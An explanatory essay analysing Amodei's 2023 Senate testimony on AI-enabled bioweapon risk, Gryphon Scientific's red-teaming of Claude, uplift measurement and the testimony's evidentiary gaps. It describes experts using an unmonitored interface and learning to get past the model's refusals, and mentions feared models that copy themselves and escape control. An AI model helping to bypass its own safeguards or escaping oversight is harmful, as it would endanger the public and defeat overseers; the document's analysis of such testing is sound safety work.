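# AI company leaders citing biosecurity expert work in 2023 Senate testimony

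## The July 2023 hearing and what the senators were told

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a United States Senate subcommittee that AI systems might, within two to three years, enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He based the warning on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside specialists in biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or careless releases of dangerous biological agents. He called the specialists "world-class" but did not name them. They included the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and was itself developing the technology Amodei warned about.

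People who have studied the testimony closely disagree about what the experts' involvement was worth. Some think Amodei acted as a responsible executive should, by taking a question outside his field to people who knew the subject and reporting what they found. Others think the testimony relied on the experts' standing to persuade, because the evidence stayed private, and that his company had something to gain from the alarm. It is also hard to pin down exactly what Amodei claimed, because the statement he submitted does not quite match the one he read aloud.

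### The hearing

The hearing took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Future is Here* (2023), counted it as the subcommittee's second hearing on AI and the full committee's fifth that year. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), five senators attended and the session lasted two and a quarter hours.

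Three witnesses testified under oath. Amodei was the only one who spoke for a company. The other two were Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

Four days before the hearing, seven leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments at the White House, some of them on security testing and transparency. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted the hearing to lead to enforceable law, and he already favoured outside audits, a new oversight body and licences for companies doing high-risk AI development.

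Blumenthal, the chair, was receptive to Amodei. He had read the witnesses' written statements and praised their views as "objective, fact-based" before any of them had spoken. He also shortened the forecast when he repeated it, saying that a number of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that they might come sooner. That morning Axios, in *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), had described Anthropic as a company known for releasing its technology slowly and carefully. Hawley was warier of the whole industry and used his first round of questions to ask about Google's stake in Anthropic.

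The senators asked little about biology, and none asked who the biosecurity experts were. Their questions were mostly about election disinformation, privacy, musicians' rights, chip factories in Taiwan and the pay of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent text for ChatGPT. Only Blumenthal returned to the biological danger, at one point asking what qualifications the law should require of testers.

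### Language models, red teaming and uplift

The hearing concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic's is called Claude, and OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared them before the same subcommittee to the auto-complete function on a phone, on a much larger and more complex scale (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). In training, a model learns to make better predictions about text. When someone asks it a question, it predicts a likely next word, then the word after that, until it has produced an answer. Unlike a search engine, which leaves its user to find the right document and make sense of it, an LLM can explain, combine and tailor what it has absorbed, and can take follow-up questions. This is why people began to ask whether it might help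 someone with bad intentions and little training.

Red teaming means having people try to make a system do harm, so that its makers find the weaknesses before others exploit them. Amodei described it to the senators as adversarial testing "to uncover bad behavior". In biology, someone with the right background asks the model dangerous questions and judges the answers. Judging them is the hard part, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct and useful answer from a fluent wrong one.

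Even a correct answer may not matter much if the person could have found it elsewhere. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. A model that recites a textbook provides very little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Measuring uplift requires a control group that attempts the same task without the model. Amodei did not use the word "uplift" in July 2023, but his argument relied on the idea, because he singled out knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. He reported no experiment that compared people with and without a model.

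### How the argument runs

The fullest version of the argument is in Amodei (2023), *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, a six-page statement. Amodei opened by asking why someone who thinks the risks are so severe would build the technology at all. He answered that the benefits could be profound, that American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best remedies for the dangers of powerful AI often require powerful AI.

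Amodei then sorted the risks by how soon they would arrive. Bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation were already present. Misuse of biology was two to three years away, and he asked the subcommittee to focus on it above all because, as he said in his spoken remarks, such risks combined "imminence and severity". The most distant risk was that people might fail to control highly autonomous systems, possibly to the point of threatening humanity as a whole. Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all signed a public statement about that threat, but Amodei told the senators that it was hard to legislate for because it was abstract and distant, and that it might be best to approach it through more imminent risks "that serve as practice".

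The biology argument itself has five steps:

1. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that takes a high level of specialised expertise.
2. The AI systems of mid-2023 could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. If progress continued as before, there was a substantial risk that the systems of two to three years later would fill in all of them, unless someone put suitable safeguards in place.
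4. Many more people could then have the technical capability to mount a large-scale biological attack.
5. Companies acting on their own could not prevent this, so Congress should act.

The first two steps require biosecurity experts, because it takes someone who knows the field to say which pieces of knowledge are hard to find and whether a model has got them right. Amodei deliberately kept his account of the findings general. He did not say how many steps the study had covered, how many of them the models had filled in or how often they had failed, so "some" could mean almost anything from one correct answer to most of the steps. But he claimed only that the systems were showing the first, "nascent" signs of risk, which does not imply that Claude was already a competent guide.

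Most of the alarm comes from the third step, but biosecurity expertise is much less help in judging it because it is a forecast about AI. Amodei called it a "straightforward extrapolation". He told the senators that he was among the researchers who first documented the smooth improvement of AI systems, at OpenAI in 2018, which gave him some standing to make the forecast. He wrote in his statement that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year.

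Amodei did not multiply his growth rates together for his readers. Their product is a little under sixfold a year at his slowest rates and twentyfold at his fastest. Over the period of his forecast, that comes to between 32-fold (two years at the slow rates) and 8,000-fold (three years at the fast ones). The range is enormous, though even 32-fold growth is a large change. But these figures measure only what goes into a model. Predicting that models will "fill in all the missing pieces" also requires knowing how performance on the biology questions rises as the inputs grow, and Amodei described only the state of the models in mid-2023. He gave no older model's results on the same questions, which a reader would need to estimate a trend. To illustrate fast progress, he said that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke. The example fairly shows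 that such judgements date quickly, but it is not evidence about biology.

The fourth step has a different kind of gap, because Amodei did not explain in either his spoken or his written testimony how much of the total difficulty the missing knowledge accounts for. In his spoken remarks he called the scarcity of specialised knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks", which leaves room for others. If other obstacles exist, such as the hand skills that laboratory work demands or the difficulty of getting materials, they would remain even if a model supplied all the missing knowledge. The written version more or less allows for this by referring only to the "technical capability" to conduct an attack.

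For the last step, Amodei first described Anthropic's own precautions. The company had trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biological requests and built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. It was also piloting a process for telling other AI laboratories about the risks it discovered. But he argued that not every developer would be so careful, and that a malicious group could build its own system, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt a model that someone had released to the public. Released models whose trained parameters anyone can download are now called open-weight models. In 2023 most people, including Amodei, called them open source.

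Under questioning, he was more measured about open models than his opening remarks might suggest. He granted that those released so far posed "relatively limited" risks, and he thought the smaller and medium-sized ones had a place. He was concerned about more capable open models in the future. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model is willing to do. It can do none of this once it has released the parameters. So if the forecast was right about the most capable models, good behaviour by Anthropic would not be enough to prevent misuse.

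### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei made three requests. The first was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, to keep the technology away from bad actors and to maintain the American lead. He described this chain as running from the lithography machines that make advanced chips, through the chips themselves, to the finished models on the servers of companies like his own. He wanted frontier developers to be required to meet stringent cybersecurity standards, because a thief who copies a model has in effect exported it.

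Amodei's second request was for compulsory testing. New and more powerful models should have to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests", both at checkpoints during training and before release. The tests should give priority to the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials, but could also cover bias, privacy and signs that a system might escape human control. In his oral remarks he added that the testers should include third parties and government national security experts. The White House commitments already bound some companies to such testing, and he thought legislation could go further by requiring it for all models and barring the deployment of those that failed. He wrote that, given how hard AI systems are to control, these standards might bring about "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be a necessary outcome.

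Finally, he asked for funding for research into how to measure what AI models can do. Nobody could yet discover everything a model was capable of without releasing it widely, and he feared that without better methods any regulator would become a "rubber stamp". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, should oversee the work, and that the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power, could help support research that did not depend on a corporation.

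The biology finding supports some of these requests more directly than others. It is a direct reason for testing, because if dangerous knowledge may appear in a model without warning, someone should look for it before release. It also supports security against theft, since the maker's safeguards would not protect a stolen model. The finding is less closely related to the controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Those controls make sense as a way to keep hostile states and well-funded groups from building frontier models, but Amodei forecast that AI would give new abilities to people who lack expertise, and they would be more likely to misuse an existing model than to train one.

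### The authorities he invoked

Because Amodei had decided to leave out the details, he had to give the senators other reasons to believe him. He offered several, some much stronger than others.

The collaboration with "world-class biosecurity experts" comes first in both versions. This description indicates that people with relevant expertise took part in the study, but not who they were, how many there were, whether Anthropic paid them, or whether they agreed with the conclusion, particularly the two-to-three-year forecast. Amodei named no biosecurity expert or firm in his written or spoken testimony, although in the written statement he did name the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as a developer of tests for whether autonomous systems could escape control.

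He also described the work as an "intensive study" over six months, which is some evidence that it was serious but doesn't show whether its result was right.

In his written statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had briefed US government officials and staff of private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He mentioned only the officials in his spoken testimony. A unanimous reaction from people with access to the details carries some weight, especially if some of them worked on biological threats, but Amodei did not say whether they did. He also did not say that any of them had tested the findings, and their alarm at a company's briefing does not confirm what was in it.

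Amodei's written statement contains two further appeals that he did not repeat in his opening remarks. In one, he noted that Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments on security, had "mentioned some similar concerns" in testimony to the Senate on 8 March 2023. Matheny was the only outside authority Amodei named on the biological risk, and Matheny's testimony was the only support for it that the public could look up. However, Amodei claimed only that Matheny had raised similar concerns, not that he had reached the same finding.

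Anthropic also offered any interested senator a more detailed private briefing. This was probably the most valuable item for the senators, since it let them learn more than the summary told them. Towards the end of the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned that he had already talked with Amodei at least once about how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers. The public had no access to such briefings, and senators who accepted one would still have been hearing the company's account of its own study.

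### The written and spoken forecasts

Amodei's written and spoken testimony differ on the central point. In writing, he said that extrapolation pointed to a substantial risk of AI systems supplying all the knowledge still missing, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He put the whole sentence in bold, including the condition. When he spoke, he kept the sentence almost word for word up to the missing pieces, but replaced the condition with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

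The official record is safer than the press transcript for such a close comparison. The press transcript, which Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, has "Andro" once and "philanthropic" twice in place of "Anthropic" in Amodei's opening remarks, and Hendrix advises readers to check quotations against the video.

Two smaller changes have the same effect. The first signs of "risk" in the written text became the first signs of "danger" in the spoken version. The written text also refers to a wider range of actors with the technical capability to conduct an attack, while the spoken version refers to more actors carrying out attacks, which is a claim about events as well as knowledge.

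It would be unfair to call the omission a deception. Amodei had only a few minutes to summarize six pages, so he had to leave something out. Right after the forecast, he described Anthropic's mitigations and called for a policy response, so an attentive listener would have understood that he thought safeguards could help. At least one senator, Blumenthal, had the written version.

Still, the written and spoken predictions differ, because the written one is about what happens without safeguards. It could have been right even if models became highly capable in biology by 2025 or 2026, and their makers guarded them well enough that no one could get dangerous help. Someone who had heard only the spoken prediction would expect many more people to be able to mount attacks by then, and would count it against Amodei if they weren't. A senator deciding how urgently to legislate would also weigh the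 two differently, because the written condition leaves open that voluntary measures might be enough.

Amodei's forecast varied further in his answers to questions. In one reply he spoke of biological risks that were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than the "substantial risk" in his prepared text. Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do at once. Amodei returned to testing and said that, to focus minds on the biological risks, he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He again made his warning conditional, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that if nothing was in place by then to restrain what people could do with AI systems, "we're going to have a really bad time".

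### What other company leaders told the Senate

Ten weeks earlier, on 16 May, Altman had testified before the same subcommittee with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that session, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains one proposal about biological agents, made almost by accident.

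Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had asked Altman to define which systems a law should cover. Altman thought the easiest line to draw was the amount of computing that goes into a model, but he preferred to define it by what a model can do. Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind. Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but when Ossoff pressed him for an opinion, he named two. One was the ability to persuade people or manipulate their behaviour and beliefs. The other was biological, and he said that "a model that could help create novel biological agents would be a great threshold". Ossoff moved on to police use of AI predictions, and nobody returned to the subject.

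Altman cited no specialist work for the suggestion and did not claim that any existing model came near the threshold. Elsewhere in the hearing, when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for concrete rules, Altman proposed a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities and independent audits. His example of a dangerous capability was a model copying itself and escaping "into the wild". Montgomery, who wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, did not raise biology.

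Altman wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it. He said OpenAI had also used outside experts: external "AI safety experts" had red-teamed the model for problems ranging from false statements to information about the proliferation of "conventional and unconventional weapons". His source for the red-teaming was the GPT-4 system card, a safety document OpenAI had published in March 2023. Unconventional weapons would ordinarily include biological ones, but Altman's statement never mentions biology. He used the experts' work as evidence that OpenAI tests its products carefully, and drew no forecast from it.

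The senators paid little attention to biology at the earlier hearing. Towards the end, Hawley listed the harms he had noted, which were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and the degradation of elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, and Blumenthal, the chairman, remarked that the hearing had not dealt with national security. In his opening statement on 25 July, Blumenthal, who had just read the new witnesses' statements, spoke of "pandemic-grade viruses" and of biological dangers two years away. Russell and Amodei both raised the subject. Russell wanted regulators to recall any system that helped terrorists build biological weapons, but only Amodei brought a study.

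In September, a third company leader, Microsoft president Brad Smith, testified at another hearing of a Judiciary subcommittee. He endorsed in his written testimony the framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had already released, according to *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* from America's Newspapers.

Altman's remark and Amodei's warning differ partly in how much evidence they needed. Altman proposed a line that the law might draw, which could be sensible even if no model would cross it for decades, and he did not need biosecurity experts to propose it. Amodei made a factual claim about the models of 2023 and gave a date for what would come next, so the strength of his warning depends on the work behind it.

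## What the biosecurity consultants did and what they found

Gryphon Scientific was a research and policy consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, that advised government agencies and companies on biological dangers. It had worked in the field since 2005, according to the professional services firm Deloitte. For most of that time it studied laboratories and public health rather than AI. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* includes studies of laboratory safety and of China's biotechnology industry. In April 2024 Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets, and by then it was describing Gryphon as at the forefront of AI safety.

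Gryphon's most prominent assignment came out of a dispute over gain-of-function research, experiments that may make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. The Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this research in October 2014, and the National Institutes of Health wanted an outside analysis of its risks and benefits. Gryphon won the $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Part of the analysis covered how information from such research could be misused, a question similar to the one Anthropic would later ask about language models.

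In a 2019 paper, Gryphon researchers studied how long a new biotechnology takes to reach people with little skill or money. They estimated that it takes less than four and a half years from discovery, and perhaps less than three and a half by the end of the 2020s. So when Anthropic approached Gryphon, the firm had relevant experience and already thought that dangerous abilities spread quickly.

Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, earned a doctorate in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2001. From December 2002 to March 2003 he ran the biological analysis laboratory of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says* covers a talk in which he used breweries to explain the work. Brewing equipment can also serve a weapons programme, so the inspectors had to find out whether a brewery really made beer and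 whether it could have made something more dangerous. This experience is good preparation for judging how people might misuse a tool that has innocent uses, but less obviously for predicting how fast AI will improve.

### How Anthropic came to hire the firm

Most of what the public knows about the study comes from Casagrande (2023), *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, which he submitted to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December. He wrote that Gryphon had been working with LLM developers since February 2023, and that Anthropic had originally asked it to red-team the models. The February start roughly fits Amodei's "six months".

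Anthropic's blog post the day after the hearing did not name the firm either. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) named it in November, reporting that Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the biological red teaming of Claude. Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more about the findings, but Casagrande said the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be".

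Casagrande described the people who did the work as staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. This fills in some of what Amodei left out, but not how many people there were or whether Anthropic also used experts from elsewhere. By December Gryphon was working with several developers, and Casagrande mostly wrote of "frontier LLMs" without naming them, so some of his findings may concern models other than Claude.

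### The questions and the answers

Gryphon's team began with a rubric of several dozen fixed questions. The questions probed the important gaps in knowledge along the whole technical path to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to using it. Covering the whole path guards against a common weakness of red teaming, in which a tester finds one alarming answer and reports it as typical.

They asked the model each question at least ten times. An LLM's output is partly random, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of whether the model can answer the question reliably.

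Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or invented things, but that they answered almost all of the questions accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always. He found useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the path.

The kind of help the models could give depended on what the user already knew. Experienced scientists could get help with the later stages, which ordinary scientific training does not cover. People with less training could get help choosing among options and working out why a procedure had failed. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could solve common problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

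The postdoctoral comparison is probably the most striking part of the statement, because people would expect a chatbot to fail at troubleshooting. Much of troubleshooting is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Still, the comparison is one specialist's opinion of written advice about one virus, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether a beginner could follow that advice.

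Casagrande gave no scores. He also did not say whether two experts ever graded the same answers separately, which is the usual way to measure how much a grade depends on the grader.

### Why "at least sometimes" is not reliable help

A model can be "accurate at least sometimes" and still be nearly useless to someone who needs many right answers in a row. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers, not Gryphon's results, under the assumption that each answer is independent of the others.

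If a model has a 20% chance of answering any given question correctly, the chance that it gets all ten tries wrong is 0.8^10, or about 11%. It will therefore give at least one right answer about 89% of the time, and a tester could fairly report that it answered almost all of the questions correctly at least once.

Suppose a task has six linked steps, each step requires a right answer, and the user takes the first answer the model gives. If the model is right 20% of the time at each step, the chance of completing all six is 0.2 to the sixth power, or about 0.006% (1 in 16,000). If it were right 90% of the time, the chance would be 53%.

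| Chance of a right answer at each step | At least one right answer in ten tries | Six linked steps right in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 53% |

The chance of success also depends on the user. Someone who can recognise a right answer can keep asking until one appears. With up to ten tries at each of the six steps, that person would complete all six about 51% of the time, even with a model that gives a right answer only 20% of the time. A credulous user of the same model would almost always fail. An unreliable model is therefore much more useful to an expert than to a beginner, which complicates Amodei's warning because he was mainly concerned about people who lack expertise.

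Real models tend to repeat errors they have learned, so ten tries often help less than ten independent ones would. But a user can look up some of the steps elsewhere, and Gryphon found that the models were already reliable on some of the critical questions.

Anthropic explained in its blog post *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that causing harm often requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information. Its experts had therefore started by defining how accurate a model must be, and how often, to be dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish these thresholds or say how close the models came to them.

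### What Anthropic published the day after the hearing

In the post, published on 26 July 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had spent more than 150 hours over six months with "top biosecurity experts" who tested its model. That averages about six hours a week, or roughly one month of full-time work for one person in total. Amodei called the study "intensive", which seems generous for the experts' share of it, although the figure presumably excludes the time Anthropic's own staff put in.

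The 150 hours were probably enough for the rubric. If "several dozen" questions means about 50, ten answers to each would make 500, which allows 18 minutes per answer. But the experts also had to devise the questions and learn how to work with the model, so they can't have had much time left for anything larger, such as an experiment with a control group.

The experts used a special secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applies to its public product, and they learned how to get past the model's refusals. They were measuring the knowledge in the model rather than what an ordinary customer could get out of Claude. That is the right thing to measure for a forecast about future models, because safeguards may fail and someone who stole a model could remove them. But the findings are weak evidence of how dangerous Claude was to the public in July 2023.

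Anthropic's post reported that straightforward changes in training had meaningfully reduced harmful answers. The company had also added classifiers, programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model, to make it harder to collect a chain of expert-level answers. Both measures were already in use in its public model. The post gave no figures for either, so readers can't tell whether the training changes eliminated a third of harmful answers or nearly all of them. Even so, this part of the study supports the condition about guardrails in Amodei's written forecast.

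Anthropic found that the unguarded model sometimes produced sophisticated and accurate knowledge at an expert level. This happened often in some of the areas the experts studied, but not in most. Anthropic thought that such a model could speed up a malicious person's work compared with having only the internet, and could enable them to do some tasks they otherwise couldn't. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

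### The test on earlier versions

Gryphon and the developers also tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year before the study, to find out whether the models were getting better at the questions. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, though Casagrande doesn't make clear whether that means 10,000 times each or in total. Either would be a large improvement on ten tries, which cannot distinguish a model that is right 20% of the time from one that is right 10%.

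The earlier versions were significantly less able to answer. Casagrande concluded that the errors models made in 2023 would be less of an obstacle in the next generation, perhaps as soon as the following year. He thought the timing of the study was lucky, because his team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier, when models did not understand scientific concepts, and models that could truly help someone misuse biology might already have been available a year later.

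The test gives some evidence of a trend on the biology questions themselves, which Amodei's testimony lacked. It counts against the possibility that models were getting better at jokes and computer code but not at answering questions about dangerous biology.

The way probabilities multiply across linked steps also gives some reason to take an early trend seriously. In the illustration above, raising the chance of success at each step from 20% to 50% still leaves the whole chain almost certain to fail, but raising it to 90% makes the chain more likely than not to succeed. Steady progress on single questions could therefore look harmless for a long time and then start to matter fairly suddenly.

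The test shows that models were improving, but not how quickly. Casagrande published no scores, and "significantly less able" could describe a rise from 10% to 20% or from 10% to 80%. The comparison covered a year at most, but Amodei was forecasting two or three years ahead. He also predicted that models would fill in *all* the missing pieces, which depends on the hardest questions. An average over a dozen or more questions can rise even if models improve only on the easier ones.

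It is also unclear what "simulated" means, because Casagrande did not explain how the developers made a current model stand in for an old one. They may have used smaller models, which would fit Anthropic's remark that models became more capable as they got larger, but this is a guess. If so, the result partly reflects differences in model size and only indirectly shows change over time.

It is also unclear whether Amodei had this result when he testified. Casagrande described the test in December without saying when it took place. Anthropic's July post mentions the effect of model size but includes no comparison with earlier versions.

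### The workshops

In a separate project for Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which kinds of misuse were most dangerous and what gaps in knowledge were preventing it. Anthropic wanted the answers so that it could train its models not to help with such misuse. Besides weapons aimed at people, the experts listed harms such as damage to ecosystems and to the part of the economy that depends on biology. Casagrande hoped the list would stop developers from taking too narrow a view.

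The workshop experts gave opinions about what a future model might make possible if nobody controlled it. Casagrande did not report that they had tested a model or endorsed a forecast, so the workshops should not be read as support for the warning, and these experts should not be counted among the specialists behind the red-teaming result.

### The three accounts compared

The testimony, the post and Casagrande's statement describe overlapping work but make different claims, which need different kinds of evidence. A claim about what a model answered needs only a careful record of its answers. A comparison with other tools needs the same task done with those tools, and a forecast needs a trend and some reason to expect it to continue.

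| Claim | Amodei, written testimony, 25 July | Anthropic, blog post, 26 July | Casagrande, statement, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models could do (observation) | Fill in some of the harder steps, incompletely and unreliably | Give expert-level answers sometimes: rarely in most areas, often in others | Give useful information at every step, and answer almost all questions correctly at least sometimes |
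| Whether they were improving at biology (observation) | No results given | More capable as they get larger | Earlier versions significantly worse |
| Whether they beat other sources (comparison) | Some of the knowledge needed is not on Google or in textbooks | Advantage over the internet alone "likely small today" | Red teaming alone cannot show this, and no large enough experiment exists |
| What comes next (forecast) | Substantial risk of filling in all the missing pieces in two to three years, without guardrails | Risks may become real in two to three years, if unmitigated | Models that could truly aid misuse might exist in 2024 |

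Amodei described the observations more cautiously than his expert, Casagrande, did. He told the senators that the models could fill in "some" steps, while Casagrande found that they helped at every step. Part of the difference may be that Amodei was speaking of the harder steps and Casagrande of the whole path. Casagrande also wrote more than four months later and had seen other companies' models. Nothing in his statement suggests that Amodei exaggerated what the testers saw.

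Anthropic made a weaker forecast in its post than Amodei did, though the dates were similar. Amodei spoke of all the missing pieces, while Anthropic wrote only that "we worry" about risks that might be realised within two to three years rather than five or more. Those risks were a faster route to harm and access to some new tasks.

Casagrande's date was earlier than either, so by December at least one of the experts thought the danger might come sooner than Amodei had forecast. This is the closest available answer to whether the experts shared Amodei's forecast. Casagrande's agreement carries some weight, though perhaps less than his opinion of the models' answers, because he too was extrapolating from the trend in the models.

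The accounts differ most on how the models compare with other sources. From Amodei's remarks about Google and textbooks, a listener would naturally conclude that the models were already giving people something they couldn't get elsewhere. Casagrande wrote plainly that the red teaming could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable anyone, or whether an LLM was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library.

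An experienced biologist can say from memory that a practical technique isn't in the textbooks. That judgement is valuable, but experts don't always know what a determined outsider can find. To check such a judgement, someone would have had to give the same questions to people with only a search engine and see how they did. Nothing in the three accounts indicates that anyone did this for the red-teaming study.

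Anthropic knew that this measurement was missing. In the post, it called measuring the speed-up from an LLM relative to, for example, a search engine "a very important experiment" to run repeatedly on present and future models. Its claim that the advantage was "likely small" was therefore an estimate that this experiment had not yet tested.

Amodei did not tell the senators that the models' advantage was "likely small today", which would have been useful for them to hear. He did say that the models were incomplete and unreliable, which conveys some of the same caution. But a model that is often wrong may still be more useful than a search engine that finds nothing, so its unreliability does not show how large the advantage is.

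Another early study, a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, also had no comparison group that used only the internet. Small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make the most dangerous agents widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, describes the exercise and uses the term "marginal risk" for what a comparison with an internet-only group would measure, which is nearly the same idea as uplift.

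The gap also appears in Casagrande's spring 2023 briefing to officials at the White House, where he brought a box of a dozen test tubes. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes held the ingredients for something that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe. Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024) reproduces a longer extract from the same report, which identifies the chatbot as Claude and adds that Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* identifies it as ChatGPT, so it is safer not to name the model.

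The box showed that a chatbot could name a set of ingredients and that a scientist with the right connections could buy them. It did not show that a beginner could have done anything with them, since the materials were not infectious without skilled laboratory work, or that the list was hard to obtain without a chatbot. Chemjobber, a chemistry blogger, was scathing about how easily such a prop impresses non-scientists, and thought university libraries were probably a much better source for anyone with bad intentions, though this opinion is no better tested than the one Chemjobber was criticizing. Some of the officials whom Amodei described as disquieted may have been reacting to this box, and if so, their alarm is weak evidence about uplift.

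Casagrande called the lack of large, rigorous comparisons a major shortcoming of the work so far. Gryphon had by then helped the RAND Corporation with a small planning experiment, but he regarded its results as preliminary. He wanted experiments big enough to determine whether LLMs lower the barriers more than conventional information technology does, and which kinds of help matter most, so that developers would know what to block. Anthropic eventually ran its own controlled studies, which *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes as small.

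## The case for relying on biosecurity specialists

Anthropic's earlier research on red teaming used crowdworkers, members of the public who do small paid tasks online. They are good enough for many harms, because almost anyone can tell when a chatbot has insulted someone or explained how to commit fraud. But an AI engineer often cannot tell a correct answer about biology from a confident wrong one, and the wrong one may well sound more alarming.

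Anthropic called work with experts who had decades of experience its "most important starting point". Before anyone questioned the model, the experts helped decide what kind of information is dangerous and how someone would have to combine it to do harm. Engineers working alone could easily have got this wrong. For instance, they might have trained a model to avoid naming frightening diseases while it still answered a mundane practical question that attackers struggle with. They could also have blocked ordinary students.

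Anthropic thought biologists needed to work with LLM experts. It wanted the two groups to spend a combined 100 hours or more working closely with a model, partly because the biologists had to learn how to get the best out of it. At the hearing, Bengio similarly called for specialists in national security and in biological and chemical weapons to work with AI researchers on defences against dangerous AI. He added that the organisations doing this research should not be for-profit, a condition Anthropic did not meet.

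If Amodei had judged the biology himself, he would have been doing what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgement on matters outside one's field of expertise (Ballantyne 2019, *Epistemic Trespassing*). Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, show that real experts do this too, giving the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more forgiving of trespassers than most philosophers are, but they still require them to have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. By that standard, Amodei did well to consult Gryphon rather than trust his own impression of Claude's answers.

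The senators had even less choice about deferring to specialists. Blumenthal introduced the three witnesses as "true experts", but their expertise was in AI. The study was the only source for what was said about biology that afternoon that came from people who worked in the field.

### Blumenthal's question about testers

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal asked near the end of the hearing whether legislation should set qualifications for the people who test AI models. He recalled a conversation in which Amodei had described testing Claude 2, the model Anthropic released that month, with "world-class biosecurity experts". He thought Amodei might also have mentioned a company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task". Blumenthal saw an enormous difference between the two groups of testers.

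Amodei said he was "spiritually" very aligned with the idea, but he would not name the other company or criticise it. He called the episode an example of how developers can trust a test, with the best intentions, and later find out that its results were misleading. He said "the key" in biology had been to have world experts and to "zero in on a few things", but that it might be something else in other fields. He would endorse requiring a very high level of expertise, but thought it mattered more that the process have "some living element", so that testers could drop a test once they learned it was no good. He compared regulators to people a few years after the invention of flight, who knew very little about why aircraft crash and needed rules they could update as they learned more.

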